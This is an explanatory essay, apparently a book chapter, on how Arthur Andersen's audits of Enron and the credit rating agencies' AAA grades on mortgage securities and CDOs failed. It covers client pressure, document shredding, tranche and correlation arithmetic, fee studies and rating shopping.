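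Andersen also did much of Enron's internal auditing, the checks a company runs on itself. Enron called the combination an "integrated audit". Robert Jaedicke, an accounting professor who chaired the board's audit committee, thought Enron benefited from having Andersen involved every day and helping design complex transactions from the start. Lord Wakeham, another committee member, worried that Andersen might be too close to Enron's managers, but most directors did not.

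### February and March 2001

On 5 February 2001, fourteen senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. One of them, Michael Jones, summarised the meeting in an email the next day, part of which the subcommittee published. The partners discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest as both Enron's finance chief and manager of the LJM partnerships, how much he earned from them, and whether Enron disclosed enough about them. They called one source of Enron's profits "intelligent gambling". They decided to keep the client because they believed Andersen had the right people and procedures to manage the risk.

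The partners also estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, according to documents reported by Fox News (2015). CNN/Money (2002) described the prospect of that money as a primary consideration in the decision to keep Enron as a client. The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago* reported Andersen's explanation that it reviewed every year whether to retain Enron and that this memo was routine. Both accounts may be true. An annual review is a sensible safeguard, but these reviewers had a large financial reason to keep Enron.

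Andersen had already put Enron in its "Maximum" risk category in 1999 and 2000. Duncan and four other partners signed the 2000 assessment, which included the phrase "Form over substance transactions". They had therefore noticed that Enron's deals might exist mainly for their effect on the accounts.

Andersen had given Enron's directors some warning. In February 1999 it gave the audit committee a one-page list of accounting issues, each marked high risk in at least one respect. Duncan's notes for the meeting included the words "many push limits". A lawyer for another Andersen partner at the meeting confirmed that the auditors had discussed this with the committee. Jaedicke did not remember the phrase. He said that when the committee asked how Andersen felt about the transactions, the auditors usually said they were comfortable.

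On 12 February 2001, a week after the partners' meeting, Duncan told the audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the disclosures about the partnerships and would give Enron a clean opinion. Enron's directors later told the subcommittee's staff that they had not known about Andersen's doubts about the accounting, or about Berardino's visit to Enron's headquarters that month. But the subcommittee found that Andersen had briefed the audit committee on Enron's high-risk accounting once or twice a year since 1999. The committee's members had rarely or never contacted Andersen outside meetings. Senator Collins asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, and he replied that auditors who did so would not last very long.

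Bass lost his role the following month. He had questioned the Raptors and, in 2000, Enron's plan to report a $50 million gain on a video-on-demand venture with the film-rental chain Blockbuster. The Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* describes a series of emails in which he tried to warn colleagues. Enron's managers called him "too rule-oriented" and later "cynical". Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* quotes the line "Client sees need to replace Carl" from an Andersen executive's notes.

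Bass testified that Duncan had appealed to Enron on his behalf, but that Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, had refused to reconsider. Bass objected to a client telling the firm whom its auditors could consult. His removal is the clearest evidence that Andersen gave way to pressure, because it can't be explained as an accounting mistake. Enron's directors said they had not known about the removal either.

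### How Andersen ended

On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a $544 million charge and the $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. On 8 November it said it would restate its accounts back to 1997. The corrections for Chewco, JEDI and LJM1 cut four years of profits by $508 million, or about a fifth. Banks and trading partners lost confidence, the rating agencies cut Enron's debt to junk, and the company filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

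By then Andersen's staff had destroyed many of their records. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel* (2002) gives the sequence. On 12 October Nancy Temple, a lawyer at Andersen, sent a reminder of the firm's document policy, which required staff to keep the essential audit papers and dispose of the rest. On 22 October Enron announced that the SEC was asking about the partnerships. The next day Duncan called an urgent meeting of his managers about following the policy, and staff shredded paper and deleted computer files. Andersen's lawyers told them to stop only on 9 November, after the SEC had sent the firm a subpoena. By January 2002 the committee's investigators had found no employee who objected.

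Andersen itself reported the destruction to the authorities, dismissed Duncan and blamed him for the shredding. Temple told Congress that she had not instructed him to shred anything. Duncan later pleaded guilty to obstructing justice and testified against the firm.

In March 2002 federal prosecutors also charged Andersen as a firm with obstruction. Clients had already begun to leave, and now left in large numbers. A Houston jury convicted the firm in June. Because the SEC does not accept audits from a convicted firm, Andersen agreed to stop auditing listed companies by the end of August. The Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal* puts the number of Andersen employees who lost their jobs at 28,000.

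The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). The law punished people who "corruptly" persuaded others to withhold documents from an official proceeding. The trial judge told jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. The Court held that the crime required awareness of wrongdoing, and that jurors had to find a link between the destruction and a particular proceeding that Andersen foresaw. It did not find Andersen innocent, and prosecutors did not try the case again. The ruling came nearly three years after the firm stopped auditing listed companies.

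### Andersen's answer to the Powers report

Powers and colleagues concluded that Andersen had failed in its professional duties, both in auditing Enron's accounts and in warning the board about weak controls. Andrews (2002), in *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*, replied the next day that the report was a self-review meant to protect Enron's leadership by shifting blame. He argued that bad business decisions by Enron's executives and directors had brought the company down, and that only Enron's officials were responsible for using its shares to fund the partnerships.

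Andrews had some reason to question the committee's independence. Herbert Winokur, one of its three members, had been an Enron director since 1985 and had chaired the board's finance committee. But Winokur took no part in the passages that judge the board. The other two members, who had joined the board only after the scandal broke, found that the board had failed in its duty of oversight. That finding would be surprising if the report had been designed to protect the board.

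The two sides also disagreed about who had refused to cooperate. Andersen's spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron* that the committee had rebuffed Andersen's attempts to give it information. Powers and colleagues said Andersen had shown them only some of its working papers and had not let them interview any of its knowledgeable staff. The Senate subcommittee, which had the power to demand documents, later partly supported Andersen on the question of warnings. It found that much of what was wrong at Enron had not been concealed from the directors, and that they had knowingly allowed the high-risk accounting.

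Andersen's strongest argument concerns Chewco, where Enron may well have hidden the cash security from Andersen. That argument doesn't apply to the Raptors, because Andersen knew how they were structured. Andrews was right that an auditor isn't responsible for a client's bad investments, but Andersen's job was to make sure the accounts showed the losses.

### The client, the side business and the partners

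Andersen as a whole had little to gain by keeping Enron happy. If Enron's fees were about as profitable as the firm's other work, and approving its accounts put the whole firm at risk, the expected penalty for approval outweighed the profit from keeping Enron as a client unless the yearly chance of ruin was below about 1 in 190.

Andersen's partners probably did not expect Enron to ruin the firm. In 2001, according to PBS (2002), Andersen paid a $7 million fine over its audits of the rubbish company Waste Management, which had overstated its earnings by $1.4 billion, and $110 million to shareholders of the appliance maker Sunbeam. The firm survived both payments, which came a few months after the February meeting but concerned audits that were years old. A partner who expected Enron to cost Andersen about as much as Sunbeam would have weighed $110 million against fees that might reach $100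 million in a single year.

Most of Duncan's work came from Enron, so he had more to lose than the firm did if the client left. He was in a similar position to the partner who gains by giving in even though her firm loses. But fourteen senior partners agreed to keep Enron, and Andersen's leaders knew it was a dangerous client. Duncan's incentives may explain why the Houston team kept accepting Enron's figures, but they don't fully explain why the partners above him agreed to keep the client.

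The $25 million audit fee alone would have given Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron as a client. Many critics blamed the other services Andersen sold to Enron, which brought in more than the audit, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 later barred auditors from selling most such services to the companies they audit. Andersen's fees for advice on the Chewco and LJM transactions totaled $5.7 million between 1997 and 2001, little more than a tenth of what Enron paid it in 2000.

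That advice could distort the audit even though the fees were small. Once Andersen had told Enron that the Raptors complied with the rules, its auditors could reject them only by saying their own firm had been wrong. The auditors may also have found it hard to see the fault, as suggested by Moore and colleagues' experiments, in which people who had taken a side could not set it aside afterwards. A ban on auditors checking their own firm's advice would have solved this problem, but lower consulting fees would not have.

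### What the studies of fees found

A single audit cannot show whether selling other services to clients usually weakens auditors. From February 2001, the SEC required US companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for audits and for other services, so economists could compare thousands of companies.

In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) used roughly 3,000 of these disclosures to look for signs that managers had adjusted profits. One sign was accruals, the adjustments that make profit differ from cash because accountants record income and costs before or after money changes hands. A company that reports a profit of 100 but takes in 60 in cash has accruals of 40. If a statistical model predicts accruals of 25 for a company like it, the other 15 are "discretionary" and may reflect managers' choices.

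Companies that paid a larger share of their auditor's fees for non-audit work had larger discretionary accruals. They were also more likely to meet analysts' profit forecasts exactly or beat them by a small margin, which managers can arrange with a minor adjustment. Companies that paid high audit fees showed the opposite pattern. Share prices fell slightly when companies disclosed high non-audit fees. Frankel and colleagues took this as evidence that audits tend to be weaker when the auditor also does other work for the client.

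Their result depends on how well the model predicts normal accruals. A fast-growing company may have unusual accruals and buy a lot of advice without the advice affecting the audit. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, studied companies from the same period and adjusted for how well each was performing. They found no link between the mix of fees and accruals that raised profits. A link remained for accruals that lowered profits, but managers who wanted a lenient auditor would seldom want those. They also found no link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts.

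DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) looked at refusals instead of accruals. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* examines which of more than a thousand financially distressed companies received a going-concern warning. Companies that paid more for non-audit services were no less likely to receive one, and neither audit fees nor total fees made a difference. DeFond and colleagues suggest that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations more than they feared losing fees.

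Clients have trouble influencing an auditor's decision on a going-concern warning, because an auditor who omits one is likely to be exposed within months if the company fails. Enron, by contrast, looked profitable, its disputed accounting concerned the treatment of complicated deals, and nobody corrected its 1997 accounts for four years. Auditors may therefore resist client pressure over going-concern warnings and still yield to it on questions like how to account for the Raptors.

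A client that matters little to an audit firm can matter a great deal to one of its offices. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) tested whether this dependence makes auditors lenient. It covered several thousand US clients of the Big Five, the dominant audit firms at the time, and measured how large each client was compared with the others at the office that audited it. If dependence made auditors lenient, an office's largest clients should have had higher accruals and fewer going-concern warnings. Instead, they had lower accruals, and those in distress were more likely to get a warning. Reynolds and Francis attribute this to the bigger lawsuits and greater damage to the firm's name that follow a failed audit of a large client.

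Together, these studies weigh against the claim that consulting fees or large clients usually corrupt audits. They are weaker evidence about rare failures, since a few dozen compromised audits would hardly change an average over thousands of companies. The accrual measures also miss some of what happened at Enron. Chewco kept more than $600 million of debt off the balance sheet in most years, and accrual measures don't detect missing debt. It is reasonable to conclude that Enron was unusual, but not that its fees had no influence.

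### A penalty that came after the harm

Enron's share price peaked at $90 in August 2000. The latest full-year accounts available to investors at the time were for 1999, and Enron later cut the profit it had reported for that year by $248 million, more than a quarter. By the end of November 2001 the shares were worth 26 cents. Andersen lost its business over the next nine months, too late to help anyone who had relied on its audit opinions.

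The penalties also bore little relation to the size of the audit failures. Waste Management's $1.4 billion overstatement was larger than the $508 million that Enron removed from its reported profits for 1997 to 2000, but Andersen was fined only $7 million for it. The Enron case destroyed the firm because of the shredding and the criminal charge that followed.

Investors may have begun to distrust Andersen's other audits before it was charged. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that shares in its other clients fell in the three days after it admitted in January 2002 that documents had been destroyed, and that shares in the Houston office's clients fell further. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) instead attribute the fall to other news at the time that affected energy companies, many of which were Andersen clients. If they are right, there is little evidence that investors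 lost trust in Andersen's other audits, even after learning about the shredding.

The threat of ruin can still make a firm careful, and the surviving firms presumably learned from Andersen's collapse. But Andersen's partners would have had to foresee that collapse, and their recent experience gave them little reason to.

Bass faced consequences too, although he had not given way. According to AP's *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron*, the Texas board that licenses accountants found that he had violated professional standards in his work on Enron and revoked his licence. The case was still in dispute nearly ten years after the collapse.

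## How risky mortgages came to be rated AAA

A few years after Andersen failed in its audits of one client, Enron, the credit rating agencies failed in their ratings of tens of thousands of securities made from American home loans. Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 such securities in 2006 and 2007, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a Senate subcommittee report. By 2010 most of those rated AAA had been downgraded to junk.

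Many of the loans were subprime, meaning the borrowers had weak credit records. Subprime lending grew from about $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. Terms also became looser, and in 2005 about 43 percent of first-time buyers put no money down. Loans like these would not normally support a AAA rating, but they did because of how banks divided up the losses and how large the agencies assumed those losses could be.

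### From a pile of loans to a grade

A bank buys several thousand home loans and places them in a separate company. The bank then sends the rating agency a file that lists details of each loan, including the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and whether the borrower proved his income. An analyst runs the file through the agency's loss model, which estimates how many borrowers will default and how much money selling their houses will recover.

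The bank divides the right to the borrowers' pooled payments into slices called tranches. Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, describes the arrangement as a waterfall in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010). Payments go to the top tranche first, and each lower tranche is paid only after the one above it has received what it is owed. Losses hit the bottom tranche first and then move up.

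Suppose the pool holds $500 million of loans, and the model estimates losses of 20 percent in a severe downturn. The lowest tranches, worth $100 million, would absorb all of those losses, so the agency can rate the other $400 million AAA. If the model estimated 22 percent instead, the AAA tranche would shrink to $390 million. Investors might accept 5.5 percent a year on AAA securities but want 8 percent on lower-rated ones. Moving that $10 million out of the AAA tranche would then cost the bank an extra $250,000 a year in interest, so it has good reason to argue with the analyst.

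A committee of the agency's analysts decides the ratings and may depart from the model's result. The bank pays the agency's fee, and if it dislikes the rating it is likely to get, it can take the deal to another agency.

This work became the agencies' largest source of growth. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash. By 2006 Moody's earned 44 percent of its revenue from rating pooled securities and 32 percent from rating corporate bonds, its traditional business, according to *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009). In the model by Mathis and colleagues, an agency stays honest only while enough of its income comes from sources other than complex products.

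Issuers wanted these securities graded on the same scale as ordinary bonds, so that investors whose rules referred to ratings could buy them. AAA is a demanding standard on that scale. Fitch estimated that 0.19 percent of corporate bonds rated AAA default within ten years, compared with 7.26 percent of those with the lowest investment grade. Fewer than 1 percent of corporate bond issues were rated AAA, but about 60 percent of pooled securities were.

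### Two loans and two tranches

Coval and colleagues use an example of two loans to explain how pooling produces safe securities. Each loan pays $1 or nothing, with a 10 percent chance of default. A bank pools them and sells two tranches of $1 each. The junior tranche loses its money if either loan defaults, while the senior tranche loses its money only if both do.

If the two defaults are independent, the chance of both is 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent, so the bank has made a security one-tenth as likely to default as either loan. But this result depends on the default correlation, which measures how much the loans tend to default together. If each loan has a chance of default p and the correlation is c, the chance that both default is p² + c × p × (1 − p). With p = 0.1 and c = 0.3, this gives 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7 percent.

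| Default correlation | Chance that the senior tranche loses | Chance that the junior tranche loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two chances always add up to 20 percent, so correlation moves risk from the junior tranche to the senior one without changing the total. If one borrower has defaulted, the chance that the other will is 10 percent when defaults are independent and 37 percent at a correlation of 0.3. An agency that assumes independence when the true correlation is 0.3 understates the senior tranche's risk nearly fourfold, even if its estimate for each loan is exactly right.

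The agencies had little practice in estimating this number, because they had built their reputations by grading companies one at a time. Mortgages in a pool were also likely to default together, because they were often made in the same places in the same year and a fall in house prices would hurt all the borrowers at once. While prices rose, borrowers who couldn't keep up the payments could refinance or sell, so the few years of subprime records understated how often these loans would default when prices fell. Levin notes that traditional fixed-rate mortgages defaulted at rates of 1 to 2 percent. Everyone expected the new kinds of loan to have higher default rates, but nobody knew by how much.

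Some of the assumptions were crude. In March 2007 the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch about its model on a conference call. According to the firm's chief executive, whose account Coval and colleagues reproduce, Fitch's staff said the model assumed that house prices would keep rising by a low to mid single-digit percentage each year. They said the model would begin to break down if prices stayed flat for long, and would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent a year. They also said a 2 percent decline might damage even securities rated AA or AAA.

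### Repackaging the tranches

Banks also bought tranches from many mortgage pools, combined them into a new pool, and divided that pool into tranches, creating a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). This repackaging can produce more AAA securities, but it compounds any mistake in the original estimates.

The senior tranches of two of these two-loan pools can be put into a new pool with its own senior tranche, which loses money only if all four loans default. If each loan has a 10 percent chance of default and defaults are independent, this happens 0.01 percent of the time. If defaults are still independent but the true chance is 20 percent, each original senior tranche loses money 4 percent of the time, four times the estimate, and the repackaged one loses money 0.16 percent of the time, 16 times the estimate. If each loan's chance of default is 10 percent as expected but all four default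 together, the repackaged tranche loses money 10 percent of the time, a thousand times the estimate.

Banks mostly repackaged the middle tranches, which were harder to sell. Coval and colleagues simulated this with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years, investors recovered half their money on a default, and the correlation within each pool was 0.2. The bottom tranche took the first 6 percent of losses, the middle tranche took losses from 6 to 12 percent, and the top tranche took the rest. The middle tranches earned the lowest investment-grade rating. When Coval and colleagues pooled all 40 middle tranches and divided the new pool at the same points, everything above its bottom 6 percent earned AAA.

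They also changed the assumptions to see which grades survived. The table omits plus and minus signs.

| Tranche | Starting assumptions | Bonds default at 7.5% | Bonds default at 10% | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, top | AAA | AAA | A | A |
| Original, middle | BBB | B | CCC | BB |
| Repackaged, top | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Repackaged, middle | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | B |

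The original top tranche lost its AAA grade when defaults doubled, but its expected payments fell by only 0.01 percent. The repackaged middle tranche, which started with the same grade, lost half its expected payments. Even the repackaged top tranche was less solid than it looks in the table, since its grade dropped from AAA to the B range when the default rate rose from 10 to 12.5 percent. The simulation also assumes that defaults in different pools are unrelated. A nationwide fall in house prices raises defaults in many pools at once, so real CDOs were probably more fragile than the simulated ones.

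According to Moody's, the share of CDOs built from other pooled securities rose from 2.6 percent in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006. The securities in them did very badly. The price of one index of 20 BBB tranches made from subprime loans fell from a peak of about 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents in August 2008. A CDO filled with securities like those had almost no chance of paying its AAA investors in full.

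### How many AAA grades failed

House prices peaked in 2006. By January 2007, nearly 10 percent of subprime borrowers were behind on their payments, two-thirds more than a year earlier. On 10 July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities, and two days later S&P downgraded 498. Many banks, insurers and pension funds could hold only investment-grade securities, so they had to sell, and buyers disappeared.

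Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. According to the Senate report, which used data from the asset manager BlackRock, 93 percent of the subprime securities issued with an AAA rating in 2006, and 91 percent of those issued in 2007, were below investment grade on 8 February 2010.

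| Year of issue | Prime, fixed rate | Alt-A, fixed rate | Subprime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3% | 10% | 11% |
| 2005 | 39% | 73% | 53% |
| 2006 | 81% | 96% | 93% |
| 2007 | 92% | 98% | 91% |

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission gave a lower figure in its final report of January 2011, which said that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The commission included mortgage securities of every kind and counted any downgrade, even by one step, whereas the Senate's 93 percent covers only subprime securities and counts only falls to junk.

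These differences do not fully explain the gap. Counting any downgrade should give a higher share, not a lower one, and even the prime loans of 2006 had a failure rate of 81 percent in BlackRock's data. The rest of the gap probably comes from how each source counted. The commission used only Moody's grades, while BlackRock's table does not make clear which agency's grades it used or whether it counted securities or dollars.

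By February 2008, Moody's had downgraded at least one tranche in 94.2 percent of the subprime deals it rated in 2006. A deal counts even if only its lowest-rated tranche was downgraded, so the figure is weak evidence of how AAA securities performed.

A downgrade means that the agency now thinks default is more likely, but an investor in a solid top tranche might still receive every payment. Repackaged tranches, however, did suffer large losses. By early 2009, financial institutions around the world had written down more than half a trillion dollars, of which over $200 billion came from severely downgraded CDOs, according to a summary by Benmelech in NBER's *The Credit Rating Crisis*.

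### Pressure inside the agencies

Staff at the agencies knew that strict standards could lose them business. Exhibits from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations show that in May 2004 an S&P employee reported losing a huge mortgage deal from the Japanese bank Mizuho to Moody's and linked the loss to S&P's criteria. Another S&P employee complained that the agency could have released a new version of its model months earlier if staff had not had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share".

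S&P had a revised model for CDOs in the summer of 2005 but held it back for more than a year. Levin says internal emails show that managers expected the new model to force downgrades of existing CDOs, disrupt the market and weaken confidence in S&P's grades, and that they struggled to justify using it only on new CDOs. In July 2006 S&P also changed its mortgage model and began to require 40 percent more loss protection for subprime securities with a BBB grade. It did not retest the securities it had already graded, and neither did Moody's when it tightened its own model. An investor could therefore own two BBB securities of the same kind, one of which would not have earned that grade under the new model.

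Former employees of both agencies told the subcommittee in April 2010 that managers refused to reassess old deals for fear of losing market share, according to *Committee hears of rating agency inertia as crisis built*, a trade press report. S&P has since adopted a policy of retesting securities within a year of changing its model.

Analysts also had little time. Despite record profits, both agencies were short of staff, and bankers wanted to close complicated deals within days. Levin describes bankers who swapped in worse loans at the last minute or pushed for the removal of analysts who resisted. The agencies sometimes kept such analysts off deals, much as Andersen had done with Carl Bass. Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he did not believe the agency was getting its CDO ratings wrong in 2005, but that it was spending far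 too little on getting them right. Similarly, in Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, an agency spends less on analysts during a boom.

Parts of two deals from early 2007 were rated AAA despite analysts' concerns. In the first, an S&P analyst asked colleagues whether poorly performing loans from the subprime lender Fremont needed special treatment in a Goldman Sachs security. One replied that S&P did not treat Fremont's loans any differently, although three weeks earlier S&P analysts had circulated an article about the lender cutting ties with 8,000 brokers over bad loans. Another checked that the credit scores were current and told the analyst to go ahead. Moody's and S&P rated five tranches AAA, and all five later fell to junk. The second deal was a CDO named Vertical. A UBS banker failed to cooperate with analysts on it, and one S&P analyst wrote that such deals were unlikely to perform. Both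 agencies still rated Vertical's top tranches AAA in April, and six months later most of its tranches were junk.

SEC staff examined several rating agencies in 2008 and found, in a passage that Coval and colleagues quote, that analysts and managers generally understood how their actions affected profits and how this could conflict with accurate ratings. One analyst wrote that her firm's model missed half the risk of a deal, and added, "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A manager at the same agency hoped that everyone would be rich and retired before the CDO market collapsed.

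Investigators chose emails like these from large collections, and a missing line can change an email's meaning. In one exchange, a banker at Merrill Lynch agreed to a higher fee on the understanding that Moody's would seek "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". That excerpt alone reads like an offer to buy a grade, but in a longer version Moody's replied that its analysis was independent of the fee. The subcommittee learned of the longer version the day before the 2010 hearing, and Levin corrected the record himself.

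Frank Raiter headed S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005. His *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) lists the SEC's lack of oversight as the first cause of the rating agencies' failure. By law, the SEC could not examine the substance of the agencies' models.

### Honest error or bent judgment

One explanation for the failure is that the agencies used poor models and scarce data in good faith. Another is that fees biased their judgment. Under either explanation, AAA securities would collapse when house prices fell, so the collapse doesn't show which is right, though the two explanations differ in their other predictions.

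| Point of comparison | Honest error predicts | Judgment bent by fees predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from the model | Some help the bank and some hurt it | Most help the bank, above all when the model's answer is bad for it |
| Staff who do not depend on winning deals | They make the same assumptions | They make harsher assumptions |
| A better model arrives | The agency soon applies it to old securities too | The agency delays it, or limits it to new ones |
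| Who else was fooled | Almost everyone | Mostly outsiders |

Some evidence suggests that the agencies made honest mistakes. Regulators had tied banks' capital requirements to the ratings, and banks kept AAA tranches themselves. When the market stopped, investment banks held hundreds of billions of dollars of poor assets, though some of these were securities they had not yet managed to sell. Fitch's staff were open about their house-price assumption when an investor asked. The agencies' critics also had trouble persuading others before the market stopped. In 2005, a committee of central bankers concluded that conflicts of interest were no worse for pooled securities than for ordinary bonds, because concern for their reputation restrained the agencies in both markets.

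The failure of prime loans is also evidence of honest error, but of a different kind. Agencies had decades of data on prime fixed-rate mortgages, yet 92 percent of the AAA securities made from them in 2007 fell to junk. A shared belief that house prices would not fall across the country can explain this, while a shortage of subprime records can't.

S&P's year-long delay of its new CDO model, however, is hard to explain as a technical mistake, since S&P already considered that model better. The first week of July 2007 also looks bad. S&P issued over 1,500 new mortgage ratings that week, almost as many as in an average month that spring, and began its mass downgrades days later. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* raises the possibility that the agencies hurried ratings through before the market closed, but cites no document that proves it. In August, Eric Kolchinsky, a managing director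 at Moody's, warned his superiors that bankers were under enormous pressure to turn their stocks of loans into CDOs, and that Moody's could not go on rating new deals the old way when it was already reconsidering deals from the spring.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared a top agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of its main model. They found that the agency often favoured the bank by rating a larger share of the CDO AAA than the model allowed. These increases grew over time, and the usual explanations could not account for them. They were largest where the model had allowed the smallest AAA share. For example, a CDO allowed 60 percent AAA by the model would tend to receive a larger increase than one allowed 75 percent.

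The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the most severe downgrades. If analysts had been honestly correcting a model they knew was too harsh on some CDOs, the adjusted CDOs should have done no worse than others. But the CDOs with the largest adjustments may also have held the riskiest assets from the start, which would have hurt them more in any slump, so this part of the evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

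Griffin and Tang's earlier paper, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), avoids much of this difficulty by comparing two departments of one agency. The ratings department brought in business by rating new CDOs, and the surveillance department monitored CDOs after they were sold. Both used the same model, but the ratings department used more favourable assumptions. Changes in a CDO's assets did not explain the difference, nor did long gaps between the two departments' reports or the market's collapse in 2007. CDOs that benefited more from the difference were also more likely to be downgraded later. Investors seem to have missed it, since the yields on the CDOs did not reflect it.

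If the ratings department had followed the surveillance department's procedures, about one CDO in five would have had an AAA tranche that failed the agency's main tests. This is strong evidence that commercial incentives affected the ratings, and it suggests by how much. About four in five would still have passed because the surveillance department used the same flawed model. The comparison cannot show whether fees had shaped that model.

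It also can't show whether the analysts knew they were being generous. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, people who had taken a side made biased valuations in private and barely noticed. The same could have happened to rating analysts who dealt with bankers every day. Days after the first mass downgrades, Ian Bell, who ran S&P's European ratings of pooled securities, wrote to colleagues about the possibility of "an Arthur Andersen event" at S&P. He told them that he had never seen a more ethical organisation, that he thought greed played little part in its motives, and that if S&P fell, he expected the cause to be arrogance.

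## Shopping for a lenient auditor or rater

Shopping means asking several gatekeepers for a judgment and hiring the one who gives the most favourable answer. Companies can do this with auditors, and banks could do it with credit ratings. Because the banks chose which ratings to publish, the ratings investors saw could have been too high even if every agency judged honestly. An AI buyer does something similar by taking a refused request to another vendor.

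### How a bank shopped for a rating

Before 2008, a bank with a new mortgage security to sell could show it to several agencies before hiring any of them. Jerome Fons, a former Moody's managing director, testified that issuers invited agencies to review the loans and give preliminary ratings (WatersTechnology, *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire*). SEC staff reported in 2008 that an agency was typically paid only if it issued the rating. According to Griffin, Nickerson and Tang's *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), a bank that disliked a preliminary rating could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating secret. The bank could also share selected parts of one agency's feedback with another.

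Eric Kolchinsky told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that, while he ran Moody's team for these CDOs, he managed to refuse just one particularly questionable deal. The banker then got the two AAA ratings he wanted from another agency. Brian Clarkson, then Moody's president, acknowledged in 2008 that shopping for ratings was common and that people in the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal but not been hired to rate it.

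An agency that refused one deal could also lose many others. According to CFO, 26 banks arranged the 368 mortgage-based CDOs that the SEC examined, and 11 of them accounted for 92 percent. Those 11 averaged about 31 deals each. S&P apparently usually charged about $500,000 for a large CDO, so one such bank's CDOs could be worth roughly $15 million to an agency, though regular customers could negotiate discounts. The 12 largest arrangers of CDOs were also among the 13 largest arrangers of mortgage securities, so a bank unhappy with an agency's answer on one product could withdraw its business in the other.

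### Why the best of several honest answers is too high

Suppose two agencies rate a bond honestly and independently, and each is equally likely to rate it one notch too high or one notch too low. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from AA to AA-minus. Each agency is right on average. But if the issuer publishes only the higher rating, the published rating is too low only when both agencies rate the bond too low, which happens a quarter of the time. The rest of the time it is one notch too high, so on average it is half a notch too high.

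Real errors vary in size, so the table assumes that they follow a bell curve and gives the average number of notches by which the published ratings are too high.

| What the issuer publishes | Typical error of half a notch | Typical error of one notch | Typical error of two notches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only rating it asked for | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The better of two | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| The best of three | 0.42 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
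| The best two of three | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

Investors could correct for an inflated rating if they knew how many agencies the issuer had asked. They could also treat a missing rating as a bad one. Shopping therefore does the most harm when investors do not realise it is happening.

Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so issuer payment alone can't explain why ratings went so badly wrong thirty years later. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, argue that the securities had changed. In their model, the agencies are honest, and an issuer can get one or two private ratings before deciding which to publish. Publishing both makes investors surer of what they are buying, so they pay more, but hiding the lower rating makes the security look better.

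Suppose the extra certainty from publishing a second rating is worth 10 to the issuer, and each notch on the average published grade is worth 40. If the two ratings are 0.2 notches apart, publishing both lowers the average by 0.1 notches and costs the issuer 4, so it publishes both. If they are two notches apart, publishing both costs 40, so the issuer hides the lower one. Agencies seldom disagree much about a simple bond, but they may well disagree about a CDO. Skreta and Veldkamp cite figures showing that sales of one kind of CDO grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006.

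In the model, issuers also have a reason to design securities that are harder to rate, because when ratings vary more, the best one available to them is higher. But when ratings become too unreliable, investors ignore them and issuers stop paying for them.

Skreta and Veldkamp have to assume that investors don't correct for ratings shopping. They defend this by noting that the past record came mainly from simple securities, whose ratings had been sound. That is plausible for the first few years of a new product, but less plausible for large investors who bought CDOs year after year and could have asked the banker which agencies had turned a deal down.

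In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) assume that only some investors, the trusting ones, take ratings at face value. A pension fund manager might do so because his pay hardly depends on how the fund's bonds perform, or because a rule tells him to buy whatever has a good rating. Sophisticated investors, such as hedge funds, recognize an inflated rating and pay less for the bond. The agencies in this model may also lie, though lying does some damage to their reputations.

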